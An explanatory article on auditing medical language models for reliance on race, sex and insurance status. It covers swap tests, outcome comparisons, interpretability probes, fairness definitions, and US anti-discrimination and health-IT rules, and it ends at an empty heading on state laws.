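# Auditing medical language models for reliance on race, sex and insurance status: counterfactual, outcome and interpretability tests

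## Medical language models and the three ways to test them for bias

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to follow. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the next piece of text well across a large collection of books, articles and web pages. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A medical language model is any such program in clinical use, including general chatbots that doctors consult and models that hospitals have trained further on their own records.

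An audit for bias checks whether a patient's race, sex or insurance status changes what the model recommends when it should not. Race and sex are protected attributes, which means that law or ethics forbids treating people differently because of them without justification. Most anti-discrimination law does not list insurance status, but auditors often check it too because it is correlated with income and race in the United States.

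Clinicians adopted these tools very quickly. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of their queries concerned clinical decisions. Paperwork is the other large use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians reported using AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, compared with 17% for help with diagnosis.

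Laypeople also increasingly ask the models for triage advice, that is, how urgently a symptom needs care (Bontrup, 2026, *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*). Insurers use them too. Since January 2026, private companies in six US states have reviewed requests for more than a dozen procedures under traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The government invited them to use tools such as AI and machine learning, and a clinician must review every denial (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Vendors tend to sell such products simply as "AI", so an auditor may first have to ask whether a product contains a language model, and which one.

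### Why auditors look for inherited bias

American emergency departments already treat similar patients differently. Most use the Emergency Severity Index, on which a triage nurse rates each patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals and used what happened later in each visit to identify patients whom nurses had rated as less urgent than they were. Black patients' risk of this undertriage was 18.5% higher than White patients', after adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and hospital. But Black patients also had a slightly higher risk of being rated too urgent, and women had a lower risk of undertriage than men.

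*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) compared patients who arrived with the same complaint. For chest pain, the average triage level was 2.62 for Black patients and 2.55 for White patients. Nurses put nearly all of these patients at level 2, which brings priority for a bed, or level 3, so the gap means that roughly seven more in every hundred Black patients than White patients were put at level 3. Physicians then gave the Black patients with chest pain more intensive work-ups, which suggests that they had not been less ill on arrival.

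Pain treatment shows similar gaps. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pain Management of Children* reports that, among 8,347 children with a broken limb at one Boston hospital, Black children's adjusted odds of receiving an opioid were 0.61 times those of White children, although Black children were more likely to get some kind of painkiller. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an emergency department where 60% of women and 67% of men with similar pain scores got a painkiller. Not every setting shows a gap. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* reports undertriage rates of 8.3% for Black patients and 8.5% for White patients in children's behavioural-health visits.

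Language models learn from text that people in this system wrote. If an opioid order follows the words "Black" and "fracture" slightly less often in the training text than it follows "White" and "fracture", a model predicts the text better by making the order slightly less likely after "Black". Training pushes the weights in that direction even if nobody intends it.

Bias can also enter a model more directly, through its training labels. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) include a model they had trained on short patient cases paired with the urgency levels nurses had assigned. This kind of training treats any bias in the nurses' levels as part of the correct answer.

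Inherited bias is still a hypothesis about any particular model, so each model has to be tested. The one that Aljohani and colleagues trained on nurses' levels was the most consistent of their ten models when they varied the patient's background. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 of 24 studies found bias, but nearly all of those studies tested models that are now old. In Young and Matthews's larger 2026 study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

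### How a model turns a note into an answer

An invented patient's triage note reads, "52-year-old Black man, chest pain for two hours, pulse 104, no regular doctor." The hospital's software adds the question, "Does this patient need a bed at once, Yes or No?"

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. "Black" is probably one token, while a rare drug name might take four or five. Each token becomes a long row of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model mixes information from earlier tokens into every row and then transforms the result. The row for "pain" therefore soon contains some information from "chest", "52-year-old" and "Black". By the last layer, the row for the final token holds a summary of the whole note and the question, and the model produces its answer from that row.

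A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. They change with each new note, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and computes 3,584 activations per token at each layer, or about 100,000 per token in total.

From the last row the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token on its list. Only two of them matter much here, "Yes" and "No", and the useful quantity is the logit difference *d*, the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". If all other tokens score very low, the probability of a "Yes" is

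P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the user or the vendor chooses. Say the note gives a logit difference of 1.0. At a temperature of 1 the probability of "Yes" is 73%. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, so about 27 runs in 100 would return "No" for the very same note. At a temperature close to zero the higher-scoring token wins practically every time. For a longer answer the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one, and many current models produce pages of intermediate reasoning in this way before they reach the "Yes" or "No".

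This matters to an auditor because a shift inside the model may not change its answer. Suppose that replacing "Black" with "White" raises the logit difference from 1.0 to 1.4, which raises the probability of "Yes" from 73% to 80%. An auditor testing at temperature zero sees "Yes" both times and records no change, but one who samples each note a thousand times sees about 70 more "No" answers for the Black patient.

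### Proxy features

Deleting the word "Black" from the note does not remove all information about race, because "no regular doctor" is a proxy feature, meaning information that correlates with an attribute but is not the attribute itself. In Joseph and colleagues' data, White patients were more likely than any other group to have a primary care doctor in the hospital's network, and patients without one were assigned less urgent levels for chest pain (2.65 on average, against 2.57). A model trained on such records could learn to rate patients with no regular doctor as less urgent, which would affect Black patients disproportionately even if no note mentioned race. Postcodes and requests for an interpreter can also be proxies, as can insurance status when the audit is about race.

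A model relies on an attribute when its output depends causally on that attribute, either directly or through a proxy. But some proxies also carry medical information. For example, a patient who needs an interpreter may have given the nurse a less complete history, which could be a fair reason for caution.

### One patient, three tests

The easiest way to look for reliance on an attribute such as race is a counterfactual perturbation test. The auditor sends the model a note about a Black man with chest pain, sends it again with "White" in place of "Black", and compares the answers. The auditor then does the same for a few hundred other vignettes, the short written cases that serve as test items. The words that signal the attribute are called the cue. The test's great strength is that each case serves as its own control. Since the symptoms and the pulse stay the same, a difference beyond the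 model's ordinary run-to-run variation must come from the cue, whereas a comparison of two groups of patients also picks up differences in how ill they were.

The auditor needs only an API, the channel through which one program sends text to a model and receives the reply, and does not have to involve patients. The test shows only whether this cue changes this model's answers on these cases. The swap leaves "no regular doctor" in both versions, so a model that relies on that phrase can give the same answer twice and pass. If a vendor updates the model behind the API, the results describe a system that is no longer in use.

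An outcome-disparity test uses data from real patients. Suppose a hospital has run the model for a year. The auditor takes every chest-pain visit, groups the visits by recorded race, and compares how often the model recommended an immediate bed. A better comparison includes only patients who turned out to need an immediate bed and counts how many the model missed in each group. The auditor needs the model's outputs, patient records that include race, sex and insurance status, and a defensible way to establish afterwards which patients were urgent. None of these is easy to get. Sax and colleagues had five emergency physicians and three nurses draw up their definitions of mistriage and checked them against hundreds of charts. Joseph and colleagues warn that staff often collect demographic details after triage, and that these details can be incomplete for new patients.

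The outcome test shows whether groups of real patients fare differently under the model, with real notes and every proxy in place, but it does not show why. Group comparisons also depend heavily on what one adjusts for, as an example from human care shows. *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* covers 13,058 hospital stays. Before adjustment, the average daily opioid dose was higher for Black patients than for White patients (81.3 versus 57.9 milligrams of morphine or the equivalent). After adjustment for differences between the patients, it was lower (83.2 versus 128.1).

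In the last test, the auditor runs the note about the man with chest pain through a copy of the model on their own machine, saves the model's internal activations, and looks for race in them. One way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell notes about Black patients from notes about White patients using only the activations. If the notes contain the word "Black", the probe's success proves little, since a model that processes a word normally carries some trace of it. Success is more interesting when the notes never mention race, because the model must then have derived race, or something close to it, from proxies.

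Even then, a model can encode race without using it. The auditor therefore switches off the internal feature that seems to represent "Black patient", runs the rest of the computation as before, and checks whether the logit difference changes. If it goes from 1.0 to about 1.4, as it did when "White" replaced "Black", there is good reason to think that race affects the answer through this feature. Interpretability tests thus examine whether the model represents the attribute internally and whether its answer depends on that representation.

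Interpretability tests require the model's weights. Only the developer has the weights of a closed commercial model, so a hospital that reaches one through an API can swap words and study its own patients' outcomes, but must ask the vendor for anything internal. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Young and Matthews note that hospitals increasingly run such models on their own hardware for reasons of privacy and cost. Academic auditors often have an open model and access to all its activations, but no patient records to run through it.

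## Deciding which uses of an attribute are improper

An auditor can use any of the three tests to find a difference, but none of them shows whether the difference is a fault. Suppose the auditor changes "woman" to "man" in a note about abdominal pain, and the model no longer suggests a pregnancy test. The model is right to rely on sex here. If the same change makes the model rate crushing chest pain as less urgent, its reliance on sex is a fault. The test records both results as a change in output, so somebody has to decide which attributes may affect which tasks, and in which direction.

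Auditors have to decide which uses of an attribute are improper before they run the tests. Almost any difference has a plausible medical explanation, so auditors who wait for the results could excuse all of them. For example, an auditor could justify a model recommending fewer opioids for women by noting that women weigh less on average, or justify it recommending more by citing studies in which women report more severe pain.

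*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a software-testing framework in which each test case states the purpose of the prompt and the fairness score needed to pass. For medicine, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, published a list of attribute and task pairs with the direction of difference they consider defensible for each. They fixed the list in a public repository on 27 June 2026, two months before their first runs. Each exemption covers only one direction. For example, patients with limited English may get earlier follow-up and more referrals than others, but later follow-up still counts against the model. The researchers chose every direction themselves, without a clinician's approval, which weakens the list.

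### Where medicine has a reason, and where it does not

Sex is the easiest attribute to justify using, but it often stands in for something more specific. A 28-year-old woman with sudden lower abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the womb), which can kill her. A model should suggest a pregnancy test for her and usually not for a man with the same pain. But a woman who has had a hysterectomy does not need the test and a transgender man may, so the list should say "patients who could be pregnant".

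Whether a model should use sex when assessing a possible heart attack depends on the decision. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly from troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Healthy women have less of it than healthy men, and on one widely used test the upper limit of normal is 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. A model should therefore treat a result of 25 as abnormal for a woman and normal for a man. Men also have more heart attacks than women of the same age, so a model judging urgency on arrival, before any blood test, could rate a 50-year-old woman's chest pain as less urgent than a man's. Auditors should still classify this use of sex as improper. An electrocardiogram takes minutes and costs little, while a missed heart attack can be fatal, so a somewhat lower probability does not justify a longer wait.

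Equations for kidney function used to include race explicitly. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The standard American equation of 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives 17.9 if he is not Black and 20.8 if he is. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the multiplier alone delayed the start of the Black man's waiting time.

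In 2021 the two main US kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race, which gives 19.2 for both men. In the validation data, the new equation typically underestimates kidney function by 3.6 units for Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 for everyone else. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces both errors. The profession decided that these errors were better than a rule under which identical blood results led to different care. Much of the medical text that language models learn from is older than that decision, so an auditor should check whether a model still applies the multiplier.

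Sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder in which stiffened red blood cells block small vessels, affects roughly one in 365 Black newborns in the United States and far fewer White ones. If the diagnosis is already in the record, race adds nothing useful, because any patient with sickle cell disease and severe pain needs strong pain relief quickly. If the cause of the pain is unknown, race may be a fair reason to add a cheap blood test, but it is never a reason to withhold painkillers. The diagnosis can also act as a proxy for race, so a model that treats "sickle cell" as a hint of drug-seeking would mostly harm Black patients.

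The wording of the task can determine whether a model should consider how common a condition is in the patient's racial group. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, asked models whether a patient's notes contained evidence of uterine fibroids or of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Both conditions are more common among Black women, but the question was about one patient's own history, so Ahsan and Wallace counted any effect of race as undesirable. Models can also exaggerate a real association. In the same study, one of Google's Gemma models was asked to invent 500 patients with fibroids, and 99% of them were Black.

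Insurance may matter when a patient has to pay for treatment. An uninsured man who leaves hospital with a prescription he cannot afford may never take the drug, so a model that suggests an equally effective generic helps him. A cheaper but worse drug is a harder case. Warfarin, an old blood thinner, costs little but requires regular blood tests and causes more bleeding in the brain than newer drugs. A list could let the model offer warfarin as long as it names the better drug first and gives cost as the reason. Insurance should not affect decisions about urgency or pain relief, since it has no bearing on how ill patients are or how much pain they are in. Bellibatlu and colleagues allow no exemption for insurance in either.

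### Four definitions of fairness

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have turned several ideas of equal treatment into formulas. Let *A* be the patient's group, *Y* = 1 if the patient truly needs a bed at once, and *Ŷ* = 1 if the model recommends one. Demographic parity requires the model to recommend beds at the same rate in groups *a* and *b*:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds compares patients with the same true need. It requires

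P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b)

both for patients who need a bed (*y* = 1) and for those who do not (*y* = 0). A weaker version, equality of opportunity, covers only the patients who need one.

Calibration within groups concerns the model's estimated probability, *S*. Of all the patients in a group with a score of 80%, 80% should turn out to need a bed, and likewise for every other score:

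P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every group *a* and score *s*

In the invented example below, a model scores each of 200 patients with chest pain at either 80% or 20%, and recommends a bed for every patient scored at 80%.

| | 100 White patients | 100 Black patients | Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds recommended | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | Demographic parity | No |
| Beds recommended, among patients who need one | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) | Equalized odds | No |
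| Beds recommended, among patients who do not | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | Equalized odds | No |
| Patients in need, at a score of 80% | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | Calibration | Yes |
| Patients in need, at a score of 20% | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | Calibration | Yes |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this model as perfectly calibrated for both races, although it misses half of the Black patients who need a bed and only a fifth of the White patients who do. Equal bed rates would not be the right remedy, because 50 of the White patients need a bed and only 32 of the Black patients do. Ahsan and Wallace also reject demographic parity as a goal for clinical models, because enforcing it can make a model ignore clinical features that are associated with race and matter to the patient. When need differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both calibration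 and equalized odds. This conflict also arises in the outcome tests.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition about individuals. A decision is fair to a patient if it would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. In symbols, for a patient of group *a* with observed features *x*,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←b] = y | X = x, A = a)

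for every answer *y* and every other group *b*. The arrow means "with the group set to". Computing the right-hand side takes a causal model, which is a set of equations stating what influences what, and three steps. The analyst first uses the patient's record to estimate the background factors that nobody recorded, then sets the group to *b*, and finally recomputes everything that the group influences, including the prediction.

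Their best-known example concerns car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone overcharges that race, even if it never records race. In a simple linear version, adding race to the calculation removes the unfairness, because the insurer can then subtract the part of the colour preference unrelated to driving. Leaving out an attribute can therefore make a prediction less fair. Defenders of the old kidney equation reasoned similarly about creatinine.

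The last of the three steps makes the definition very strict. If segregated housing exposes Black patients to worse air, and this lowers their blood oxygen, then the counterfactual White patient would have breathed better air and arrived with a higher reading. A triage model that uses blood oxygen therefore fails the test, even though no one would want a model that ignores it.

Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity. The intuition assumes that the background factors have the same distribution in both groups. A counterfactually fair model gives the same answers for the same background factors, whatever the race, so both groups then get the same mix of answers. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence,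 and equal distributions are a strong assumption. Where that assumption holds, counterfactual fairness has the same drawback as demographic parity for groups whose medical needs differ.

Some authors, such as Parziale and colleagues, use the term more loosely and call a model counterfactually fair if its output stays the same when only the sensitive attribute in the prompt changes. A counterfactual perturbation test, or swap test, checks for this and requires no causal model of society. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an auditor must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. A swap test considers a world in which one word of the note changes but clinical facts such as the patient's blood oxygen stay the same.

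### Direct effects and effects through proxies

Choosing between these worlds means choosing which causal paths to count. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, illustrate this with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. In the usual causal analysis, the direct effect of sex is the change in admission outcomes when only the sex on the form changes and the department stays the same. The indirect effect runs through the choice of department.

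The same arithmetic applies to triage. Suppose a triage model's logit difference follows the formula

d = 1.9 − 0.4 × (Black) − 0.5 × (no regular doctor)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. For the man with chest pain and no regular doctor, this gives 1.0 with "Black" in the note and 1.4 with "White", a direct effect of −0.4. If 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients have no regular doctor, the proxy adds another 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the average gap. That is small, but in a segregated city a postcode might apply to 80% of Black patients and 10% of White ones. With the same weight it would add 0.35. This indirect part is what a swap test misses.

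Whether an effect through a proxy is improper depends on the proxy. Phenomenal World (2019) describes a method that traces the effect of race along each path and keeps only the paths that the analyst judges fair. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) covers two related criteria: "no proxy discrimination", which rules out effects through named proxies, and "no unresolved discrimination", which allows an effect only if it runs through a variable that someone has justified. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026) applies this approach to patient records to separate direct discrimination from bias due to unequal access to care. A medical auditor using any of these methods must still decide which paths are fair, so a proxy such as an interpreter request needs its own row on the list.

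### Can anyone change only a patient's race?

The law professor and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the idea of changing race while holding everything else fixed. A causal diagram with separate arrows for race and neighbourhood assumes modularity, meaning that one can change either without changing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to measuring the effect of being Catholic apart from Sunday Mass, the Pope and the resurrection. Individual Catholics may skip Mass, but such beliefs and practices make Catholicism what it is, so removing them all would leave no Catholicism whose effect one could measure. They argue that race and sex likewise consist partly of social patterns, such as who lives where and who studies mathematics. These patterns are also why racial discrimination is a more serious wrong than a private dislike of attached earlobes.

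Many social scientists answer that they study the perception of race, which an experimenter can change with a name on a form. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceived race affects how people interpret everything else. They imagine a prosecutor reading the files of a Black man and a White man, both arrested in a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor would find the location expected for the Black man and surprising for the White man. "No regular doctor" could work similarly in a triage note. If a nurse took it as a sign of poverty in a Black patient and of a recent move in a White one, the nurse would picture patients who differed in more than race, even though the words were the same.

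They conclude that someone must choose which similarities entitle two people to equal treatment, and that no statistical method can make this choice because it is a moral one. They do not conclude that tests for discrimination are impossible. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that a theory of discrimination needs an account of the social meanings that make up a category and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings. This is a strong argument for writing the list and for having people other than statisticians write it.

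The objection is weaker against swap tests on language models, because the auditor changes a text and not a person. Replacing "Black" with "White" leaves the rest of the note unchanged. If the word also changes how the model processes "no regular doctor", the measured difference includes that effect, and the auditor does not need to separate it out. Bellibatlu and colleagues accordingly say that a swap tests sensitivity to a string and not a causal counterfactual about a patient. This finding is narrow but still useful. If the list permits no racial difference in pain relief and the word "Black" lowers the model's recommended dose, its use of race is improper under any theory of what race is.

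Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a criterion in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* for when an auditor can say that a model relies on race and not just on the word "Black". They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, but redness can still be called the cause of the pecking because every shade of red has the same effect. They treat race as a similar summary of many finer features, which works as a cause to the extent that different ways of changing it have similar effects. They warn that this can fail, since replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a CV may not have the same effect as replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. An auditor can test whether an explicit label, a name and a dialect all shift the model's answers by similar amounts. If they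 do, it is fair to say that the model relies on race. If only the label shifts the answers, the report should attribute the effect to the label.

### A template for the list

The list needs one row for each combination of attribute and task, and it needs to be dated before the first run and signed by a clinician who did not build the model. If a combination has no row, no difference is permitted. The auditor still reports differences in a permitted direction, but does not count them as faults unless they are implausibly large, like the 99% figure for fibroid patients. If differences in either direction do harm, the list should permit neither. Bellibatlu and colleagues exempt no differences by age because hospitals underestimate how ill some older patients are and treat others too aggressively at the end of life.

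The rows below follow from the cases above. A hospital would add its own.

| Attribute | Task | Permitted direction of difference | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Pregnancy test for abdominal pain | More tests for patients who could be pregnant | An ectopic pregnancy can be fatal |
| Sex | Interpreting troponin | Lower limit of normal for women | Healthy women have lower levels |
| Sex | Urgency of chest pain | None | An electrocardiogram is quick, and a missed heart attack can be fatal |
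| Race | Estimating kidney function | None | The 2021 equation does not include race |
| Race | Blood test for undiagnosed sickle cell disease | More tests for Black patients | The disease is more common and the test is cheap |
| Race | Pain relief | None | Race is no guide to how much pain a patient is in |
| Insurance | Choosing between equally effective drugs | Cheaper drug for uninsured patients, with cost given as the reason | Patients may not take a drug they cannot afford |
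| Insurance | Urgency and pain relief | None | Insurance has no bearing on medical need |
| Interpreter request (proxy) | Follow-up and referral | Earlier follow-up and more referrals | The first history may be incomplete |

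## What law and regulators ask for

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages one group more without good reason. European and British law call similar categories direct and indirect discrimination.

The earlier triage model, which subtracts 0.4 for "Black" and 0.5 for "no regular doctor", could involve both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The 0.4 penalty looks like disparate treatment, since two men with the same chest pain get different scores because of race. The 0.5 penalty applies to patients of every race, but it could have a disparate impact if more Black patients than White patients have no regular doctor. In the United States, a disparate impact claim usually has three steps. The complainant shows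 that the practice causes the gap, the hospital shows that the practice serves a real need, and the complainant can still win by naming an alternative that serves the need equally well and harms fewer people. A swap test mainly provides evidence of disparate treatment, while an outcome test provides evidence for the first step of an impact claim.

Disparate treatment usually requires intent, which courts look for in people and institutions. Laboratories that applied the 2009 kidney equation openly classified patients by race, so nobody would need to prove ill will. But nobody chose the triage model's 0.4 penalty, which arose in training. A hospital that finds the penalty in an audit and keeps using the model is in a weaker legal position, because it now knows what the model does. A test based on intent alone would therefore give hospitals a reason not to audit.

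Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact since 2025. In April of that year President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the 1964 law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has had a similar provision, 45 CFR 80.3(b)(2), but a hospital's lawyers would need to check whether it is still in force. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI's impact regulations, so enforcement depends largely on the agencies.

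Federal enforcers therefore give less weight than they did in 2024 to an outcome test that finds a racial gap, and relatively more to a swap test that traces a gap to the word "Black". The shift also affects how hospitals can correct a model. Retraining it to ignore the word is legally safer than canceling the penalty by adding 0.4 to every Black patient's score, because that adjustment uses race itself and someone could challenge it as disparate treatment.

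### The federal duty to look for biased tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. 45 CFR 92.210, part of HHS's rule under that section, covers "patient care decision support tools" (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). Paragraph (a) bans discrimination through such tools. Paragraph (b) creates an ongoing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six attributes. Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool identified. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the two duties on 1 May 2025.

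The rule applies to HHS itself and to anyone who receives HHS funding, which includes nearly every American hospital and most health insurers. A software vendor that receives no such funding is not covered, and selling to the government under a procurement contract does not count as receiving it. The duty therefore falls on the hospital, which often knows less about the model than the vendor does.

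The Section 1557 rule defines "tool" broadly enough to include paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Another law firm's guide, McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, lists exclusions such as software for scheduling, staffing or automated medical coding. A language model is therefore a tool under the rule when it suggests triage levels, but not when it turns finished notes into billing codes.

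The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts". In the preamble to the 2024 rule, HHS's Office for Civil Rights named several things it would consider:

- the organisation's size and resources
- whether it uses the tool as the developer intended or has customised it
- whether the developer has supplied information about possible discrimination
- whether the organisation has a process for evaluating its tools

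Such a process could consist of questioning the developer, reading medical journals and reviewing complaints. If a hospital has reason to suspect a tool uses race, the office expects it to search public sources or ask the developer. McDermott notes that the office does not say how often a hospital must reassess a tool.

By these standards, a rural clinic that asks its vendor about race, keeps the answer on file and acts on any warning may have done enough. A teaching hospital that has trained a model further on its own records would almost certainly have to do more. The rule does not require either to run a swap test or compare outcomes across groups. Paragraph (b) concerns inputs, and the main evidence it calls for is an inventory of tools and their inputs.

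An inventory works better for a formula with a field for race than for a language model. The triage model takes in one block of text, which may or may not contain the word "Black", and a vendor could argue that the model has no input variable that measures race. The safer reading is that free text counts as such a variable, so any model that reads notes mentioning race, sex or age belongs in the inventory. Proxies leave a bigger gap, because a postcode does not measure race in the ordinary sense. A model that relies on postcodes and never sees race may therefore escape paragraphs (b) and (c). Paragraph (a) still applies to such a model, but nobody has a specific duty to identify it.

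Insurance status is not one of the six attributes, but it can matter indirectly, because most Americans under 65 who have Medicare qualify through disability. A model that rates 40-year-olds on Medicare as less urgent may therefore be discriminating by disability. Separately, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 requires hospitals to screen everyone who comes to the emergency department for care, and it forbids them to delay the screening to ask about insurance. Courts have generally interpreted it as requiring the same screening for patients with the same symptoms. A hospital could be breaking that law if its triage model caused uninsured patients to get a lesser examination.

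In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. The Office for Civil Rights can order a hospital to remedy discrimination and can ultimately move to end its federal funding, but it is uncertain how actively the office will do so. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology wrote that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online compliance resources had made HHS's intentions less clear.

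### The model label that ends in December 2026

For a short time, American hospitals had a right to much of the information an auditor needs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. From January 2025, its HTI-1 rule required certified software that came with a predictive tool to offer users 31 facts about the tool. ONC called these facts source attributes, and most people called the result a model card or label. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* lists the areas they covered, including the tool's purpose, its input features, the steps taken to make it fair, outside validation and performance measures.

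The HTI-1 rule required developers to state whether a tool used race, ethnicity or language as an input and to report on its fairness in test data (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). It covered technology that learns relationships from training data and produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, a definition broad enough to include language models. It was the only federal rule that required both a list of inputs and fairness results.

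The label had two weaknesses. According to ONC's guidance, it applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of a certified product, so an app that a doctor opened on a phone did not need one. Developers also chose the fairness measure, so they could report equal calibration and leave out a gap in missed cases.

ONC is abolishing the label through its HTI-5 rule, which removes the source attributes, the requirement that developers manage the tools' risks, and the duty to keep both up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), and the old requirements formally remain in force until then.

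Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's three reasons for removing the labels: clinicians rarely opened them, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the label's real readers were the hospital committees that buy and oversee software, which answers the first reason well.

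The third reason is even weaker, because a hospital's reasonable efforts under the nondiscrimination rule depend heavily on what the developer discloses, and HTI-5 removes the developer's obligation to disclose it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and to demand them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably get such a clause, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and is less able to run its own tests.

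### Which models the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from that definition. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not patients, avoid analysing medical images or signals, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption to give more leeway to software that offers a single recommendation. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools built into health records fall outside device review.

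The condition about independent review fits language models badly, because the reasons a model writes are further output and need not describe the computation that produced its answer. If asked for its reasons, the triage model might cite chest pain and a pulse of 104. A doctor could check both facts against the record and agree with the recommendation without learning about the 0.4 penalty for the word "Black".

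For products that it does review, the FDA tends to ask for results by subgroup. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it recommends that developers report how well a device performs for different groups of patients, for example by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and whether the test data represent the patients the device will be used for. Insurance status is not one of the standard groups. The draft has no legal force, and even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation. The agency has not settled how to regulate generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" and invited comments, according to *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026).

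### State laws and insurance review

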